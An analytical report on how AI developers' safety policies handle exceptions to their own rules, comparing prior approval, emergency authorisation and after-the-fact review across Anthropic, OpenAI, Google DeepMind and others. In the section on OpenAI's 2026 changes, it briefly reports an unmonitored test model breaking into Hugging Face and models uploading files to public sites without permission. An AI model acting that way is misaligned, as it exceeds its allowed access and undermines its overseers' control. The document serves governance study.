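# Approving exceptions to AI safety policies before or after the fact

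## What an exception is and when it can be approved

An AI safety policy is a public document in which an AI developer commits to certain precautions before it trains a model further, lets its own staff use it or releases it. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published a policy by December 2025. Under most of these policies, the developer names capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for them. If a model has such a capability, the developer must strengthen its safeguards before release. Nine of the twelve policies also set conditions for halting a deployment.

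All of this takes time, and a company may want to release a model before the work is done, perhaps because a competitor has launched or a customer's contract sets a deadline. The question is whether someone with authority must approve the departure from the policy beforehand, or whether the release may go ahead and be approved, reviewed or just explained afterward.

Suppose a policy's only rule is that a model can't be released externally until the safety committee has approved a safeguards report. External release means giving anyone outside the company access to the model. In the report, the developers explain what the model can do, what protections it has and why they think those protections are sufficient. Real developers write a similar document called a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)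 cites researchers who have recommended safety cases as a key input to deployment decisions.

The company in the example has announced that it will release its model on 1 June. Tests of the filter that blocks requests about biological weapons are running late, and the committee cannot finish with the report before 22 June. The product team wants to keep the 1 June date.

### One early release, described in different ways

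If the model is released on 1 June without a finished and approved report, the release is a departure, meaning an act that does not follow the policy. The term applies whether or not the release was justified, so it covers both a release that the whole committee agreed to and one that an engineer started by mistake.

An exception is a departure that someone with authority has approved for a stated case, while the rule stays in force. For example, the committee might read the half-finished report on 28 May and allow this one model to be released on 1 June, but only to paying customers and with the biology filter set to refuse more than it probably needs to. The next model would still have to wait for its report. The US military has long used permissions of this kind. *MIL-HDBK-61A*, a Defense Department handbook on keeping products true to their specifications, defines a deviation as a written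 authorisation to depart from particular requirements for a specific number of units or a specified period, which leaves the specification itself unchanged.

A deviation report discloses a departure from the policy, but nobody rules, or has to rule, on whether the departure was permissible. For example, the company releases the model on 1 June, and on 10 June it posts a note explaining that it did so before the committee had approved the report, and why.

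With a policy amendment, the company changes the rule. Suppose that on 28 May the board rewrites it so that the committee must approve a report within thirty days of release. The launch on 1 June then complies with the policy, so there is no departure to approve or report, even though the model, its users, the release date and the gaps in testing are unchanged. All twelve policies in METR's review provide for updates, so this option is generally available. An amendment made in the week of a launch deserves closer scrutiny than one made when no launch is near.

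Sometimes, though, a company should amend its policy rather than grant another exception. Under the military handbook, officials who receive repeated requests for the same deviation should ask whether the manufacturer needs to fix its production or the requirement is too strict. If the requirement is too strict, they should ask for a change to the specification. A company on its fourth early release in a year faces much the same choice between fixing its process and amending its policy.

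A team can also avoid a rule by deciding that it does not apply, for example by arguing that a trial with forty outside customers is not an "external release". NASA, whose projects routinely ask for relief from safety requirements, treats such a claim as a request that needs approval. NASA's *Management of Safety and Mission Assurance Technical Authority (SMA TA) Requirements* (2010) requires a documented and peer-reviewed analysis from anyone who wants a requirement declared not applicable. An earlier set of training slides, NASA's *Waivers Process* (2007), rules out the excuse that a requirement is too hard, too expensive or too time-consuming.

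The terms vary between fields and have changed within NASA. The 2007 slides reserved "exception" for permanent relief from a requirement that does not apply, and proposed that new programmes stop using "deviation". Three years later, NASA had brought back "deviation" and dropped "exception". The international quality vocabulary, ISO 9000:2015, uses different terms for permission given before and after a product is made. The European Union Agency for Railways reproduces this vocabulary in its glossary, which defines a *deviation permit* as permission to depart from requirements before a product exists and a *concession* as permission to use or release a product that does not conform.

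Defence officials in Britain and the United States dropped that distinction. The British Ministry of Defence's *Defence Standard 05-61 Part 1* (2004) combined deviations, production permits and waivers into a single process called concession. US officials stopped using a separate term for later requests because the procedure was identical and people kept confusing the words.

Even the "later" permissions in these systems come before use, which is the timing that matters for an AI release. A factory asks for a concession after it has made the part but before anyone uses it, so somebody can usually still keep the part out of service. A NASA waiver differs from a NASA deviation only in that the project had already placed the requirement under formal control. A developer that seeks approval three weeks after a release is asking for a different kind of permission, because the model is already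 in use.

### When the decision can come

The table lists the possible timings from the strictest to the loosest, as they would apply to the June release.

| Timing | Who decides | What they know | What they can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The safety committee, before 1 June | Partial test results and forecasts; nothing about real use | The release itself |
| Emergency authorisation with a deadline | A duty officer on 1 June, then the full committee by 8 June | The officer: partial tests and the reason for the hurry. The committee: a week of real use as well | The officer: the release. The committee: any access after the deadline |
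| Retroactive approval, no deadline | The safety committee, whenever it takes the matter up | Complete tests, plus everything that has happened since | Further access, if the company can still withdraw it |
| Deviation report only | Whoever released the model | Whatever they knew on the day; readers learn the rest later | Readers can object, but have no power under the policy |
| No rule on departures | Whoever controls the release | Whatever they thought to ask for | The release, if they choose to |

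Before the release, the committee can refuse or attach conditions, and a mistaken refusal means a delay of three weeks. But it doesn't yet have evidence about how people will use the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists uncertainty about downstream impacts among the things that make frontier deployment decisions hard, and a more careful review in May would not remove that uncertainty. Prior approval can also come too late to be of much use. NASA advises projects to ask for relief as early as practical, because a late request may force them to undo or cancel finished work. If the committee first hears of the problem on 31 May, with the advertisements already paid for, it can still refuse or attach conditions, but doing so is harder than it would have been a month earlier.

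An emergency authorisation divides the decision between two authorities. The duty officer releases the model on partial evidence, and the permission lapses on 8 June unless the full committee confirms it. NASA's "real-time waivers" are similar. They are for work that cannot wait for the usual officials, such as when something goes wrong during an operation. Someone must first analyse and log the added risk, and the senior manager on site must make a reasonable attempt to reach the usual officials. That manager and the senior safety official then both approve the waiver for the immediate operation and for a specific period. The usual officials review it at the earliest opportunity and consider whether it needs the full process. NASA sets no date for that review, but the waiver expires at the end of its period whether or not the review has happened.

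The expiry date matters most because it determines what happens if the committee never reviews the exception. An emergency authorisation lapses and the model comes down, so the exception is in effect refused. Retroactive approval with no deadline lets the model stay released, which in effect approves the exception, even though both policies might promise "review after release".

A committee that decides late does know more. By 22 June the tests are complete, and three weeks of logs may show what users tried. Some of that knowledge can mislead. Three weeks without a disaster do not prove that the release was a sensible risk on 1 June, and customers who have built products on the model will not want to lose it. (Lawyers have a doctrine, ratification, for a principal who adopts an agent's unauthorised act after the fact.)

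A deviation report leaves the decision with whoever released the model and adds a record of it. If a policy has no rules for departures, there may not even be a record. Someone will still face the choice on 31 May, with no instructions about whom to call, so such a policy isn't the strictest of all just because it has no provision for exceptions.

### What a later refusal can undo

How much the timing matters depends on reversibility: how far the company can undo a deployment and its effects once a reviewer says no.

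Suppose first that the company hosts the model on its own servers, so users never have a copy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. If the committee refuses on 22 June, the company can switch the model off that afternoon, but if the weak filter gave someone useful instructions on 4 June, that person still has them. Later review of a hosted model therefore limits how long the exposure lasts, and whether that is good enough depends on how much harm can happen in the meantime.

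Now suppose the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers the model acquired in training, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The host then has none of its powers over the downloaded copies. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI treat this as a defining feature of such releases in their joint *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). They note that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never withdraw them afterwards. A corrected version helps only if the people running the old one switch to it. The company also cannot rely on the model's safety training, since a small number of harmful training examples can undo it.

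This means that a refusal on 22 June could not reverse the June release. Similarly, an emergency authorisation to publish weights could expire, but the weights would remain available. Tse and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their own risk categories. If a developer finds after release that a model's risk is unacceptable, the wider ecosystem has to respond, because nobody can reverse the release. For this reason, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasises every step before publication.

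Releasing a model's weights openly can't be reversed, but that alone doesn't rule out an exception. Open weights have benefits, including outside scrutiny and private use on local machines, and a model that offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere adds little risk even if nobody can recall it. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large one, even if each looked acceptable by itself. A committee that considers exceptions one at a time can overlook this cumulative risk.

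A company can also change the order of its steps. Tse and colleagues recommend considering staged release, in which outsiders first get controlled access and the weights are released later, if at all. In the example, the company could host the model from 1 June under an emergency authorisation and keep strict prior approval for publishing the weights. The committee would still review publication, which is irreversible, before it happened, and would have some evidence from real use.

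Internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff or systems, is harder to place. The rule in the example covers only external release, so the company's engineers could have worked with the model since April without departing from it. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) highlights the uses that matter most here, such as automating parts of AI research and development. An internal model is easy to switch off, but by then it may have written code that now runs in the company's systems or produced data for training its successor, and these would remain. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) states that today's internal deployment decisions shape tomorrow's external systems. A reviewer who refuses approval after two months would have to order the company to trace and check two months of work, and it is doubtful that such a search could be complete.

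### Who approves, and who finds out

Prior approval, independent review and public disclosure of an exception are separate, and none of them implies the others. A company can require prior approval but let the executive who set the launch date grant it. Another can let a release go ahead and then send the case to an outside auditor, who publishes the findings. The first company has the stricter timing, but few people would call its control stronger.

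Under NASA's 2007 slides, whoever agreed to set a requirement must also agree to waive it, unless they have formally delegated that power. NASA's 2010 standard separates approving an exception from accepting its risk. A safety official decides only whether the request is within policy, and a manager senior to the person asking then takes responsibility for the added risk. If the exception is for the person who would normally decide, the request goes to the agency's chief of safety. If the same approach were applied to the June release, the committee would judge whether an exception is permissible, and a named executive above the product team would have to take responsibility for it.

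Whether to make exceptions public is another separate choice. California's Senate Bill 53, in the passage that METR quotes, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Readers of a published framework learn the rules, but the company may or may not disclose whether it followed them on a particular day. When a model is launched externally, outsiders can at least see it and ask where the report is. They get no such signal from internal deployment, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* emphasises, and learn of it only if the company tells them. A company could break a rule requiring prior approval for internal use every week without anyone outside noticing. A much weaker rule that only required it to publish each departure within ten days would at least let outsiders count the departures.

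## What Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies say about departures

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make the Claude and GPT models, have safety policies far longer than the one-rule policy in the example. Neither policy includes a procedure for waivers or exceptions, but both have clauses that specify what happens when the company wants to depart from what it announced. These clauses are spread across sections on reporting, governance and competitors.

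Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework.

### What Anthropic has committed to do

Anthropic cut back its binding rules on safeguards when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, which left fewer rules to depart from. The policy now has a table that lists, for each dangerous capability, Anthropic's own plans and the precautions it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic promises to work towards the industry-wide precautions but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

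For some capabilities, Anthropic's own plans are close to what it recommends for the industry. If a model could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, which include filters on dangerous requests and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them. It expects this to satisfy its industry recommendation. The gap is much wider for a model that could automate the work of AI researchers. There Anthropic recommends protection that would hold even against users and thieves backed by a leading state. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, test its models and safeguards, and publish what it finds, but it doesn't guarantee how safe the result will be.

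If Anthropic released such a model without being able to stop a state from stealing it, the company would fall short of its own recommendation but would not depart from its policy, unless one of its promises about competitors (described below) applied. Earlier versions of the policy were stricter. In the change log, Anthropic describes the October 2024 version as maintaining a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so a release without them would have been a departure. Version 3.4 mainly requires Anthropic to explain the risk in public.

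Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for improving its protections, is even looser. Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments", but promises to disclose any it misses and to try not to lower a goal merely because it failed to reach it.

### Changes of practice between Risk Reports

Most of the firm commitments that remain concern procedure. The central document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In it, Anthropic describes what its models can do and how it protects against misuse, theft and misbehaviour, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Under Section 3.2 of the policy, Anthropic must then either keep its practice in line with the report or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in the next report.

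This is the closest Anthropic's policy comes to an exception clause. It requires Anthropic to report a deviation, but nobody has to approve it. Suppose the company in the example worked under this policy, and its last Risk Report described a full test of the biology filter before every release. It could release the model on 1 June with the tests unfinished and explain this in its next report. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who runs the policy, would probably still have to approve the release, because the role includes approving relevant deployment decisions. But the officer would not have to rule separately on the missing tests.

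Under Section 3.2, Anthropic should make a "strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes do not significantly increase risk. The section sets no such limit on temporary changes, although even a brief gap in a filter can do lasting harm. Anthropic also decides for itself which changes are noteworthy.

Readers may not learn of a change for months. Since July 2026, a Risk Report has had a coverage date that can fall up to thirty days before publication, and Anthropic does not promise complete information about anything after that date. If one report came out on 1 June with a coverage date of 2 May, and the next came out on 1 December, a change made on 3 May might not be reported until about seven months later.

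When Anthropic publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model without waiting for the next Risk Report. If an internal model could pose significantly greater risks than those already analysed, either by automating research or by pursuing aims its developers did not intend, Anthropic must publish an analysis within thirty days of determining that the model poses such risks. Staff may have been using the model for weeks before Anthropic makes that determination, and any delay in making it postpones the deadline.

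Risk Reports also cover decisions to deploy such models internally between reports. Under section 3.3, Anthropic must discuss how it made those decisions and "whether they appear reasonable in light of any noteworthy new information". This is a review after the fact, whereas section 3.2 asks only for a report. But the policy sets no consequence for a bad result, so Anthropic doesn't have to withdraw the model or check the work it has done. The wording also encourages judging by hindsight, since a decision that was sensible in April may look poor in August because of something nobody could have known.

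### Approval and complaints at Anthropic

Anthropic's CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on any deployment or development plans that follow from it. They then promptly inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors. This clause does not require the board or the Trust to agree.

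The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already create. This is the only decision to go ahead that requires approval from outside management under the policy. The natural reading is that this approval comes first, but Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release, and the clause does not require the model to wait for one. The policy also does not specify who decides whether marginal risk played a "major role" in the argument.

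External reviewers usually become involved even later. Anthropic must have a Risk Report reviewed externally if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits too much for outsiders to judge its conclusions. The Trust can also request a review. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within thirty days of getting the report. In the future, Anthropic would like reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report, and it may require this.

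Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer also interprets the policy, proposes amendments to it and receives reports of possible violations. For example, the officer could decide whether a product team's trial with forty outside customers counted as a public deployment. The policy doesn't require the officer to provide the kind of peer-reviewed analysis that NASA requires.

Staff who think a colleague has broken the policy can report it, anonymously if they wish, to the officer or to an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly and give the board quarterly updates. If it confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, and it "may" tell the public. In March 2026, Anthropic (2026) posted a revised reporting procedure that lets employees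 ask informally about potential violations. An employee could use this to raise a doubt before a release.

About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but does not assess the substance of its decisions. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic correctly reported the missing filter tests without considering whether it should have released the model.

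The CEO and the officer propose amendments to the policy itself, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so it doesn't have to give advance notice. It amended the policy four times between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of these changes tightened control, such as one in April that let the Trust demand external reviews. In July, by contrast, Anthropic reduced the number of people who must see the fully unredacted Risk Report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

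An amendment can also determine whether a rule applies to a model. One way a model can cross Anthropic's automated-research threshold is if AI dramatically accelerates AI progress. In July, Anthropic specified that this test is not met if the overall pace of progress is constant or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. In that case, the test doesn't trigger the extra duties, so nobody has to ask for an exception to them.

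Anthropic needs its board's approval to change a sentence of the policy, but it can change a protection described in a Risk Report and disclose the change later, which a manager under time pressure would find much easier.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the final decision

OpenAI's policy is closer to the one in the example because it includes a review of safeguards before each release it covers. OpenAI distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company may not deploy such a model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability creates an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

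OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more tests, or conclude that the safeguards are insufficient and suggest improvements. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the CEO or someone the CEO designates, makes the final decision. Leadership can reject the group's recommendation or decide without the group, because OpenAI says the group has no power to "filibuster".

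OpenAI divided the roles in much the same way in its first version, the December 2023 beta. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that the group would receive reports, leadership would decide, and the board could veto the decision. But the beta's limit on releases was simpler, because OpenAI could deploy a model only if its risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. In 2025 the company replaced this score with a judgement about whether the safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders can more easily spot a model released with a "high" score than one released on a generous judgement of its safeguards.

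Suppose OpenAI's group found on 28 May that the model in the example had insufficient safeguards, and the CEO released it on 1 June anyway. OpenAI's policy can be read either way on whether this would be a departure. It forbids deploying a High model without sufficient safeguards and makes the group responsible for assessing them, which suggests that the CEO would have broken the rule. But it also gives the CEO all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", which suggests that the CEO would have complied. The second reading fits the decision procedure better.

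If so, OpenAI has little need for an exception procedure, because its CEO can approve through an ordinary decision what another company would have to call an exception. This arrangement is strict about timing, since the CEO decides before the release. Its weakness is that the CEO can both judge whether a release is within policy and accept its risk, while NASA separates these two roles.

After a decision is made, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review it and demand information, and the board can reverse it or order a different course. OpenAI sets no deadline for such a review and does not require the CEO to bring an overruled recommendation to the committee.

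OpenAI also has a "fast-track" clause that speeds up its response to a danger but doesn't give anyone provisional permission to release a model. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for instance because staff learn that a model is less safe than they thought, the company can ask the advisory group to process a report urgently. The group's chair also coordinates any immediate reaction with leadership.

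OpenAI's rule for Critical capability is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also controls when the halt ends. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model as the first to reach this level, in cybersecurity.

Outsiders may not learn that leadership has overruled the group. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning, with redactions where necessary. It does not expressly promise to include the group's objection, although a candid account would mention it. Employees can find out more by requesting a summary of the tests and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. They can also report possible violations, which OpenAI must investigate and must correct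 if it confirms them. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI does not promise in this document to notify the board about confirmed violations.

Changes to the framework follow the same route as releases. The group recommends and leadership decides. The CEO can therefore approve a release, overrule an objection to it or change the rule that prompted the objection. At Anthropic, the board would have to approve the rule change.

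### When a competitor takes more risk

Both companies have planned for a competitor that releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability, provided it rigorously confirms what the competitor has done and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information that supports the claim that they are.

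This clause works like a policy amendment written in advance. It lowers the requirement for a whole area, such as biology, and later releases then comply with the lower one. It makes a reduction in safeguards more visible than any other clause in the framework does, although OpenAI sets no date for the acknowledgement. Staying ahead of the competitor may not mean much, because a filter that stops a tenth of dangerous requests is still better than no filter. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself judges whether it meets that condition.

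Anthropic instead lists the situations in which it must delay. These promises matter most for models that cross its automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has or will imminently have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case and Anthropic's protections are weaker than theirs. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

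That leaves out a quite likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, though it clarified in April 2026 that it may still choose to. If it goes ahead partly because of marginal risk while it thinks the industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, it must explain in its Risk Report how its models and protections compare with its competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation.

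Each company has a check here that the other lacks. OpenAI must confirm that a competitor has made a release and stay more protective than that competitor, but its own leadership can decide. Anthropic doesn't have to identify a particular release or meet a minimum set relative to the careless competitor, but it must persuade its board and the Trust when marginal risk plays a major role.

### OpenAI's changes after August 2026

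OpenAI announced the rewrite of its safety rules on 18 August 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) traces the decision to two events. OpenAI had found that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. It has since made monitoring compulsory for its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, even though this adds about 20% to computing costs. An exception procedure would probably not have helped, because nobody had seen a need to monitor the model.

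OpenAI did not publish the rewrite immediately. When it designated Astra as Critical two weeks later, it still linked to its announcement of the April 2025 framework. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would be a form of prior approval for training as well as release. But OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practices. The April 2025 framework remains the formal rule on who decides until a new version replaces it.

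OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. This is stricter in one respect than the 2025 framework, which covers internal use mainly for agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance the frontier, and for certain capability levels. A review of every model before internal deployment would take place before the model had written any code for the company's own systems.

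But in the same statement, OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 framework, the group is responsible for reviewing every deployment within its scope, although leadership can decide without it. Perhaps OpenAI was only summarising the process loosely. If it meant "may" literally, a model could advance from one stage to the next without the group's involvement even in ordinary cases. A mandatory review offers less protection if the people who want to advance the model can also choose who reviews it.

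If OpenAI rewrites its Preparedness Framework, it must also keep its *Frontier Governance Framework* consistent with the changes. That second document explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, and OpenAI regards the two documents as together describing its practices. When it announced the newer document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, a secondhand summary, OpenAI formally reviews the newer document at least once every twelve months, and those who can propose updates include its head of safety systems, chief information security officer and general counsel. OpenAI must also update the document if a model's capabilities change materially. These procedures are for amending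 the rules and would not authorise a single early release.

OpenAI has set firmer deadlines for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported in September that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, any employee can flag a suspected incident. OpenAI will disclose straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while complex cases can take longer. The safety incidents it disclosed were actions by models, such as uploading files to public websites without permission. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no similar deadline for departures by its own managers, though one would be easy to write.

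### The dispute over flexible clauses

Anthropic gives the fullest defence of flexibility. It argues that the overall risk from AI depends on what all developers do, so a rule that binds only one of them can backfire. If a careful company paused while others released poorly protected models, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

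Anthropic also cites a review of its first year under the policy, in which it found several small failures to follow the letter of the rules, including a set of tests finished three days late. It thought the extra days had made the tests better, and it concluded that its policies needed more flexibility. It now considers a fixed list of controls for future models too rigid. OpenAI's vice president of research, Amelia Glaese, defends the company's approach in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, explaining that its requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see".

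The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, disagrees with both companies. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back on pause commitments" and restore the credibility of its promises. It also tells OpenAI to take away leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group. The first demand makes sense because a company makes a commitment in advance so that it will keep to it later, when that is difficult. If it drops the commitment whenever competitors press ahead, it yields to the same pressure that made the commitment necessary. Every developer can also point to some other developer as its reason for continuing.

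If Anthropic's argument about competition is right, a company needs some way to proceed with less than ideal safeguards. That doesn't mean its executives should decide, or that they should explain themselves only afterwards. Anthropic seems to accept part of this, since it sends arguments from marginal risk to its board and the Trust. The late tests don't prove much either, because someone could have approved a three-day extension in advance without loosening the rule for everyone.

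The institute's demand on OpenAI would also allow flexibility, because the advisory group could approve exceptions itself. But it would change less than it appears to, because OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs. A CEO who lost the power to override the group could still appoint a more agreeable group within a year. For the group's refusal to constrain the CEO, OpenAI would also have to let someone else, such as the board, choose its members.

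### The clauses side by side

Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies have several clauses for approval before a departure and several for reports or review afterwards. Neither policy has an emergency authorisation, so if the board or an advisory group never reviews a case, the model normally stays in use.

| Clause | Timing | Who approves | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: change to a protection described in a Risk Report | Deviation report, generally in the next Risk Report | Nobody, under this clause | The public, if Anthropic considers the change noteworthy |
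| Anthropic: internal deployment between Risk Reports | Review of the decision in the next Risk Report | The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployments; the later review needs no separate ruling | The public, subject to redactions |
| Anthropic: going ahead largely because of marginal risk | Approval of the Risk Report, with no express link to a release date | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The public, subject to redactions |
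| Anthropic: interpretation of the policy | Whenever a question arises | The Responsible Scaling Officer | No duty to publish |
| Anthropic: confirmed violation with a material safety risk | Notice after the investigation | Nobody; Anthropic must take corrective action | The board; the public only if Anthropic chooses |
| Anthropic: policy amendment | Before it takes effect | The board, after consulting the Trust | The public, by the effective date |
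| OpenAI: release of a model with High capability | Prior approval | The CEO or a designee, with or without the advisory group | The public gets the reasoning for major deployments, subject to redactions |
| OpenAI: reversal by the board | After leadership's decision, with no deadline | The board | No duty to publish |
| OpenAI: lower safeguards after a competitor's release | Once OpenAI has confirmed the competitor's release | The clause names nobody; leadership makes final decisions | The public, with no date set |
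| OpenAI: policy amendment | Before the change | Leadership, after the advisory group's recommendation | No notice period |
| OpenAI: advance to the next stage (November 2026 statement) | Prior safety review | The advisory group "may" review the determination | No specific promise about individual reviews |

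## What other developers' policies and the law say

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each specify who must agree before a dangerous model is released. None of their governance rules explains how anyone could approve a release that breaks the policy, a gap they share with Anthropic and OpenAI. California now requires large developers to follow whatever policy they publish, which makes the gap more serious. The clearest waiver rules for AI come from two parts of the US government and were written for the government's own use of AI systems.

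### Who decides before a release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one of the plainest rules on the timing of approval. It defines Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added protections. When a model reaches a level that concerns misuse, the company writes a safety case. It then deploys the model externally "only after the appropriate governance function determines the residual risk to be acceptable". Residual risk is the risk that remains with the protections in place.

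This is prior approval, but Google DeepMind doesn't identify the "governance function" or say whether a more senior executive can overrule it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 update, welcomes several changes but calls the new governance section "thin" and objects that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

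Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with OpenAI's newer document, is more specific about who decides. Microsoft rates dangerous capabilities as low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs further protections and another round of tests. Staff then send a recommendation to the Executive Officers responsible for AI governance, arguing that the protections have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The officers "(or their delegates)" make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to discover everything the model can do. This matters because weak tests can mislead a committee as badly as having no tests.

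If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until its methods improve, so an officer who released a model still rated high would clearly depart from the policy. OpenAI's CEO, by contrast, can accept residual risk as part of an ordinary decision. Delegation is the weak point in Microsoft's process, because the framework doesn't limit whom the officers may choose, and they could choose someone who wants the model launched.

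Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) similarly requires senior leaders to approve a model's protections "prior to deployment" and to review the tests of those protections as part of a go/no-go decision. If the protections are inadequate, Amazon will not deploy the model until it has added better ones. The team that runs the tests reports a dangerous result to the chief security officer, legal counsel and the senior vice president in charge of the team that built the model. Amazon doesn't specify which senior leaders decide, so that vice president may be one of them.

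Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* can be read in two ways on who must approve a deployment. In one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk can approve it. In a later passage, the director handles deployments "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". If the company in the example worked under these rules and the Chief AI Officer was unreachable on 31 May, the director could release the model alone under the first passage but would have to wait under the second.

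xAI, which makes the Grok models, takes a more numerical approach. METR's *Common Elements* review found that xAI relied on quantitative benchmarks more heavily than most developers did. A numerical limit makes a departure easy to spot, provided the company has bound itself to the number. But xAI described its thresholds and procedures, in the version that METR quoted, as ones that it "may utilize". METR did count xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting a deployment, though not among the eight with conditions for halting development. xAI has revised its policy since. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), it sorts the behaviours it tests into potential for abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities with both harmful and legitimate uses.

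### Small trials, updates and internal use

The product team in the example might argue that a trial with forty outside customers is not an external release. Google DeepMind has a rule for such trials in a footnote, which lets it skip the capability assessment for "low-risk external deployments", meaning small, private releases to particular groups. It can do this if the governance function decides that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a dangerous level of capability.

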